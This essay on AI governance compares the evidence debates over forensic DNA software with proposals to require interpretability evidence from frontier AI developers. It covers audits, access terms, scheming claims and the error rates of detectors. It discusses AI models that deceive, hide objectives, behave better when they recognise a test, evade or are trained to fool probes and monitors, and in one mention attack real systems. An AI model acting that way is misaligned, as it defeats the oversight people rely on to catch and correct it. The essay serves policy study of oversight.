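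DNA mixtures are a harder case for Garrett and Rudin's argument. Simpler DNA programs lose information because they ignore the heights of the peaks. Continuous programs use the heights, and they aren't incomprehensible in the way a neural network is, because specialists can follow the published statistical model even if they can't do the calculation by hand. Garrett and Rudin distinguish interpretability from transparency, which means sharing a model's formula so that others can check it. Defendants mostly lack transparency with TrueAllele, and disclosure could provide it without replacing the program.

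The difficulty is greater for language models. Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks are the best current technique for raw data, such as images and large bodies of text. They point to an image classifier that identifies a red-bellied woodpecker by matching features such as its red cap to training pictures, and that was as accurate as comparable opaque models. A regulator who applied their presumption strictly would have to keep chatbots off the market until someone built one that was interpretable in a similar way.

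Garrett and Rudin would not be satisfied with the interpretability evidence that AI developers now produce, because they reject explanations added to a black box afterwards. Such explanations can be wrong, different methods often disagree, and a plausible explanation may give the system undeserved authority. All of these objections apply to circuits and sparse autoencoder features. The best answer is that researchers can test some findings about a model's internals directly, and that a probe with a known error rate is useful even if it explains nothing.

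### The argument from medicine

Some ethicists argue that hospitals should choose the most accurate diagnostic system even if nobody can explain its results, because more patients would die if hospitals insisted on a less accurate system that people can understand. Doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons, on the other hand, had a plausible reason to prefer radical mastectomy, since they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

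Researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable model trained on the same records rated people with asthma as low-risk, and the researchers inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. People with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, some of these patients could have died. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

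Someone who considers accuracy tests sufficient can rightly answer that the network had passed the wrong test. It predicted deaths under the existing pattern of care, while the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. A trial of the network in its intended role might have revealed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk, whereas the readable model revealed the problem without doing so.

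*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. AI agents that write and run code for hours without supervision are closer to those autonomous systems than a DNA program is, because an analyst reviews the program's output.

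The argument from medicine also depends on clinical trials being fair tests. A pill can't detect that it is in a trial, and the manufacturer sells the same substance it tested. DNA software is fairly similar in these respects, although nobody can measure the accuracy of a likelihood ratio the way researchers count deaths in a trial. The argument applies much less well to an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

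### Whether a clean result would mean anything

Amodei argues for interpretability mainly as a way to detect deception. He writes that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be useful, but they are plainly unreliable. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

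By his own estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in one mid-sized model. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in it, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. In a later test where the right answers were known, most sparse autoencoders missed nearly all the rare features.

Interpretability tools have caught models lying, so the serious doubt is about what it means when they find nothing. A likelihood ratio makes this precise. Suppose that a tool flags 94% of deceptive models and 2% of honest ones. The ratio for a clean result is:

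Pr(clean | deceptive) / Pr(clean | honest) = 0.06 / 0.98 ≈ 0.06

If a regulator initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was deceptive, a clean result would lower that to about 0.7%. But if the tool catches only 30% of deceptive models, because they deceive in ways it wasn't trained on, the ratio is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, and the chance falls only to about 7%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a frontier model, because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive ones to test the tool on.

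Some of the pressure for better evidence comes from interpretability researchers. Orgad and colleagues cite Neel Nanda and co-workers among those who called in 2025 for the field to focus on demonstrable results. At a workshop that year on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for offering too little that anyone could act on. Many studies also examine only how a language model predicts a single next word, although people use these models to write whole documents. Orgad and colleagues still argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that today's interpretability tools can establish alignment.

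However, an unreliable tool can still be worth requiring if its mistakes differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose the tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 50%. If these mistakes are independent, both methods miss only 10% of deceptive models. The gain disappears if the probe misses every deceptive model that the tests miss. A weak tool also raises false alarms, and the UK AI Security Institute's blue team wrongly suspected all three harmless models in its main round.

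Amodei opposed making such examinations compulsory, "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Anthropic has an interest in avoiding regulation, but he also hoped to make interpretability a commercial advantage, which would give the company a reason to support a mandate.

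Supporters of a mandate could argue that asking for evidence that doesn't yet exist can lead people to produce it. After PCAST criticised the evidence on DNA mixtures, STRmix's developers published results for 2,825 mixtures within two years. But the laboratories already knew how to do a validation study and had the data on file, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as a good result.

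### What the person deciding must understand

Good evidence is of little use if the person who approves a release doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lack of understanding is becoming more likely, because companies are under pressure to release models quickly and AI now writes some of the documents that support a decision. A polished safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) therefore no longer shows that a person has thought it through.

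One proposal is that the decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand enough to decide. The statement would cover the choice being made and how the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker would support the claim by showing that they can explain that argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and note whether it matters.

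The supporting documents would list simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth for the decision. One might be treating Anthropic's 4,100 audit sessions as independent tests, and someone would have to argue that the resulting error was small enough to ignore.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent that might secretly work against it. They found that writing out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to change both the system and the safety argument. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet tried them, so it isn't clear whether the tests could tell someone who understands a safety case from someone who has rehearsed the answers.

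The proposal doesn't directly require interpretability evidence. An executive can understand an argument based entirely on behavioural tests, just as a judge can understand, without reading the code, why a breath tester passed its checks. The difficult part is predicting what a model would do in a situation unlike any in the tests. That requires at least a rough idea of how the model works, which test scores alone don't provide.

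Someone might object that nobody understands a frontier model well enough to sign such a statement honestly, so the rule would block every release. Barrett and colleagues suggest that being unable to understand a very advanced AI may itself be useful to know. An executive who admitted this in writing would have to justify the release some other way, perhaps by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to do great harm. That was METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

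## Forms an interpretability requirement could take

A law could require only that companies let outsiders examine their models, which is possible even when an executive doesn't understand a model well enough to sign for it. A stricter law could ban any release without interpretability evidence. The table compares these two designs with three others.

| Design | What the developer submits | Who checks it | What counts as failure | Closest forensic practice |
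|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | The model, its records and time with staff | Outside auditors, by any method | Refusing or obstructing access | Code inspection under a protective order |
| Duty triggered by a claim | Internal evidence for a safety claim that tests can't support | An auditor or regulator | Making the claim without the evidence | Proving a method reliable before an expert relies on it |
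| Standard for findings | Findings, with error rates on planted faults | A second team that repeats the work | Too many errors, or a different result | A validation study that meets PCAST's criteria |
| Public record | Known faults and all changes since testing | Anyone | Leaving something out | STRmix's list of its own faults |
| Bar on release | Interpretability evidence that the model is safe | A regulator, before release | Missing or unconvincing evidence | Excluding the STRmix result in *Hillary* |

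### Access with no prescribed method

A right of access lets the auditor choose the method, which suits a field whose best tools keep changing. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, a law that required only probes would have ruled out the investigators' most effective method, further training. Developers would also find it harder to train a model to pass a test they had not seen.

Some companies already offer access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's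 chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. A company can narrow access it gives voluntarily, which is a good reason to make access a legal right.

The right would need to begin well before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

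In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that an audit lasting between a few weeks and a few months, with little access to the model's internals, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer audit with partial internal access would cost $1 million or more. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits. The paper also proposes that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

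The main risk is that auditors get access and learn little from it, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. An auditor could spend months with a model and report no problems, and readers would have no standard for judging the quality of the search.

### Terms an auditor could work under

Pickett's lawyers and Cybergenetics argued over whether reviewers could take notes, use tools and run the code, and AI auditors will face similar disputes. In a later presentation, Cybergenetics describes defence requests as "escalating demands", from reading the code to getting an electronic copy, running it and getting the full build. An AI auditor has to run the system from the start, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read source code.

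| Issue | The company's position in Pickett's case | A workable term for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten only | Auditors keep full electronic records and can take results away after a check for secrets |
| Tools | No software of the expert's own | Auditors run their own software in a secure environment that the developer can't observe |
| Running the system | Not allowed | Auditors run the model, record and alter its activations, and train copies of it |
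| Outside advice | No email to other experts | Auditors can consult named specialists who accept the same confidentiality terms |
| Breaches | Automatic $1,000,000 penalty | A court or arbitrator sets a penalty that fits the harm |

The last column draws partly on Brundage and colleagues and partly on *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The defence's proposal of a stand-alone computer would not suit a frontier model, because a copy of the weights outside the company would be a valuable target for thieves. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting auditors work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

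An interface doesn't remove the risk entirely, because an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. Sealed hardware, known as a secure enclave, could protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in use.

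Auditors also need enough time. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 got one week. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the Code's figure. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model, so the version the auditor examined will differ from the one released.

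The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. This would help with interpretability, where competent analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

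Full editorial control is hard to reconcile with protecting real secrets. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly, and the same mediators could rule on redactions. They, rather than the developer, would then decide what stays confidential, as a judge does under a protective order.

### A duty triggered by a safety claim

A requirement could exempt developers from providing internal evidence for claims that behavioural tests can support. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider such tests sufficient to show that a model has an ability or to bound its bias. They consider them insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout testing produces the same results as a model without one.

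Under this design, a developer could report a score on a hacking test without further evidence. But if it claimed that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, as Anthropic did in its August risk report, it would have to support that claim with evidence from inside the model. Courts similarly require less proof from an analyst who only describes the peaks on a DNA chart than from one who gives a likelihood ratio.

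Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
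- The company would detect subversive reasoning.

The four claims need different kinds of evidence. An auditor would check the claim about training mainly against training records, and the claim about internal use against logs. Activations could help more with the claims about tendencies and detection. A law that required interpretability evidence for every safety claim would therefore waste effort. It would be better to require whatever evidence suits each claim.

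Developers could avoid the duty by reporting a test result ("we found no sign of hidden objectives") instead of making a claim about the model ("the model has no hidden objectives"), and their lawyers would quickly learn to prefer the first wording. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to take a position on a fixed list of claims, such as Apollo's, or by treating any test result as a claim if the company uses it to justify a release. Otherwise the duty would burden the companies that explain their reasoning most fully more than any others.

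### A standard for submitted findings

Once a developer has to submit findings, someone must decide which ones are good enough. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial. Suppose that a developer claims its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Besides the refusal rate, it would submit three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
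- an experiment identifying components whose removal makes refusals much rarer
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

An independent team would then repeat the work in a secure enclave, using the developer's code and a fixed amount of computing power, and publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the findings. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. For example, the probe would have to rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. The developer and the checking team could agree to raise the minimum scores but not lower them.

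The trial would not settle the hardest question, which is whether a model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu think claims of this kind need internal evidence, but they accept only claims that the checking team can judge on a set of test examples. They also consider the full set of experiments impractical on the largest models for now, though probes and smaller experiments are feasible in an enclave on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

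A standard also needs rules about method. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Their suggested checks include running a tool on random models, trying it on new kinds of data, reporting failures as well as successes, and changing the activations to test whether a proposed cause has the predicted effect. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

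Once the checks are published, developers can train models to pass them. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce a tidy circuit, or activations that a probe reads easily, even if neither has much to do with how the model behaves in use. They ask for three kinds of evidence partly because faking all three is harder. A regulator could make faking them harder still by keeping some probes and planted faults secret.

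### What a flag or a clear result is worth

Take an invented detector that catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Suppose that 2% of the models developers submit have the fault. The probability that a flagged model is faulty is:

Pr(fault | flag) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%

For a model that the detector clears, it is:

Pr(fault | clear) = (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.004 / 0.935 ≈ 0.4%

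About three-quarters of flagged models would be sound, so a rule that blocked every flagged model would mostly block sound ones. A flag is still a good reason to investigate further. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes also flagged the model, the probability of a fault would rise to about 84%. A second team that reran the original detector would probably just repeat any false alarm, so its result could confirm that the first team did the work correctly but not that the detector is right.

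This depends on the 80% rate, which someone has to measure on known faults. If real faults are harder to find than planted ones, the true rate could be much lower. For example, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested had an average 99% chance of ranking a lie above an honest reply when the lies were familiar, but only 67% when they were of new kinds. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, the share of lies caught would fall from about 95% to about 15%.

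The table shows what would happen to 10,000 models if the invented detector really caught only 15% of faults.

| | Catches 80% of faults | Catches 15% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 160 | 30 |
| Faulty models cleared | 40 | 170 |
| Sound models flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Sound models cleared | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Chance of a fault after a flag | 25% | 5.8% |
| Chance of a fault after a clear result | 0.4% | 1.8% |

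At the lower rate, a clear result reduces the probability of a fault only from 2% to 1.8%, so it offers almost no reassurance. The developer's submission would look the same in both cases, with 80% on the front page. If a developer had trained its models to evade the detector, the true rate might fall to 5%, the same as for sound models. The probability of a fault would then stay at 2% whatever the detector reported.

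A standard could reduce this danger by requiring tests on several kinds of planted fault, including some the developer didn't choose, and a report of the worst result as well as the average. Some danger would remain, because testers can only plant kinds of fault that someone has thought of.

### White-box evidence packages

Even sound internal evidence can mislead the person who reads it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested presenting such evidence as a bundle of short entries that an auditor can cite. Each entry gives a tool's output, its source and a warning about its limits. Yoo applied tools including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens to a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed a passage from an AI law or policy.

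Another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and wrote a report on what the passage required. Yoo paired each of 60 passages with ten versions of the evidence, for a total of 600 reports. One version was a control containing internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. A high score for misuse meant that the report relied on irrelevant evidence or read too much into it.

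| What the auditor received with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The combined package produced the most useful reports, but this is only weak evidence that the internal findings helped. The package contained about 23 entries on average, compared with about three in the notes on the text, so some of the gain may have come from the extra material. On its own, the internal evidence made the reports worse.

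In 39 of the 60 control reports, the auditor was largely right about the passage but seriously misused evidence that belonged to another passage. The auditor warned that the evidence was weak in only three of those 39 reports. It also cited almost as many entries when the evidence was irrelevant (9.65 per report) as when it was relevant (10.13), so a long list of citations is a poor guide to a report's quality.

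Yoo tested how an AI model interprets policy documents, which is a very different task from deciding whether to release a frontier model. Yoo also did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. But the problem could be worse in a release decision, because Yoo's auditor could get the right answer by reading the passage, while someone judging a model's hidden objectives would have no such text to read. A regulator could copy the control by occasionally giving its examiners a package from the wrong model and seeing whether they notice, much as proficiency tests check DNA analysts.

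### A public record of faults and changes

A public record would list a model's known faults, how each was found, which versions had it, and every change to the weights, filters and standing instructions since testing. It would show which findings about the model's internals were out of date, such as a probe's error rate measured before an update, though the record wouldn't itself require interpretability evidence.

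Brundage and colleagues would have an audit's certificate lapse automatically after any material change. They admit that there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI model. Developers update their models often, so a broad definition could leave products permanently uncertified, while a narrow one could leave a certificate valid after a change like the one New York's laboratory made to FST.

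A record also lets others measure how much a fault mattered. Responding to the briefs in Pickett's case, STRmix reported that a review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand had found a particular fault in only 22. AI companies could search their logs in the same way, as Anthropic did after its models attacked real systems.

This is probably the cheapest of the five designs. Developers couldn't satisfy it by training a model differently, but they could by not looking for faults or by defining "fault" narrowly, as California's law does with safety incidents. Disclosing faults can also hurt a developer. Opponents of secret code used STRmix's published faults against it in Pickett's case, while TrueAllele had no comparable list. A law would therefore have to punish concealing a fault much more heavily than having one. It should also let developers fix a fault before publishing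 details that would help attackers.

### A bar on release

Under a strict requirement, a regulator would block a model's release until the developer had shown from the model's internals that it was safe. The developer would have to show that dangerous mechanisms are absent, which Orgad and colleagues describe as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. The regulator would then have to block every frontier model or accept evidence that doesn't support the conclusion that a model is safe.

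It is also uncertain whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that many interpretability researchers assume it does, but that hardly anyone has tested this. The review recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. A requirement that treated it as decisive could make releases less safe if developers moved staff from monitoring and security to producing the required documents.

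A bar would also give developers the strongest reason to train models to satisfy the measure. A misleading probe result could determine whether a company can sell a product that cost billions of dollars to develop, whereas under a right of access it would be one piece of evidence among many.

Supporters could answer that only a bar would make companies invest enough in interpretability or choose designs that are easier to understand. A regulator could also limit the bar to the most dangerous uses, such as agents that run for days without supervision, and exempt ordinary chatbots. This would reduce the burden, but developers would still not know how to comply. The judge in *Hillary* excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory had not validated the program, so any other laboratory could see that it had to validate its own use of the program. No developer can yet do the equivalent for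 a frontier model.
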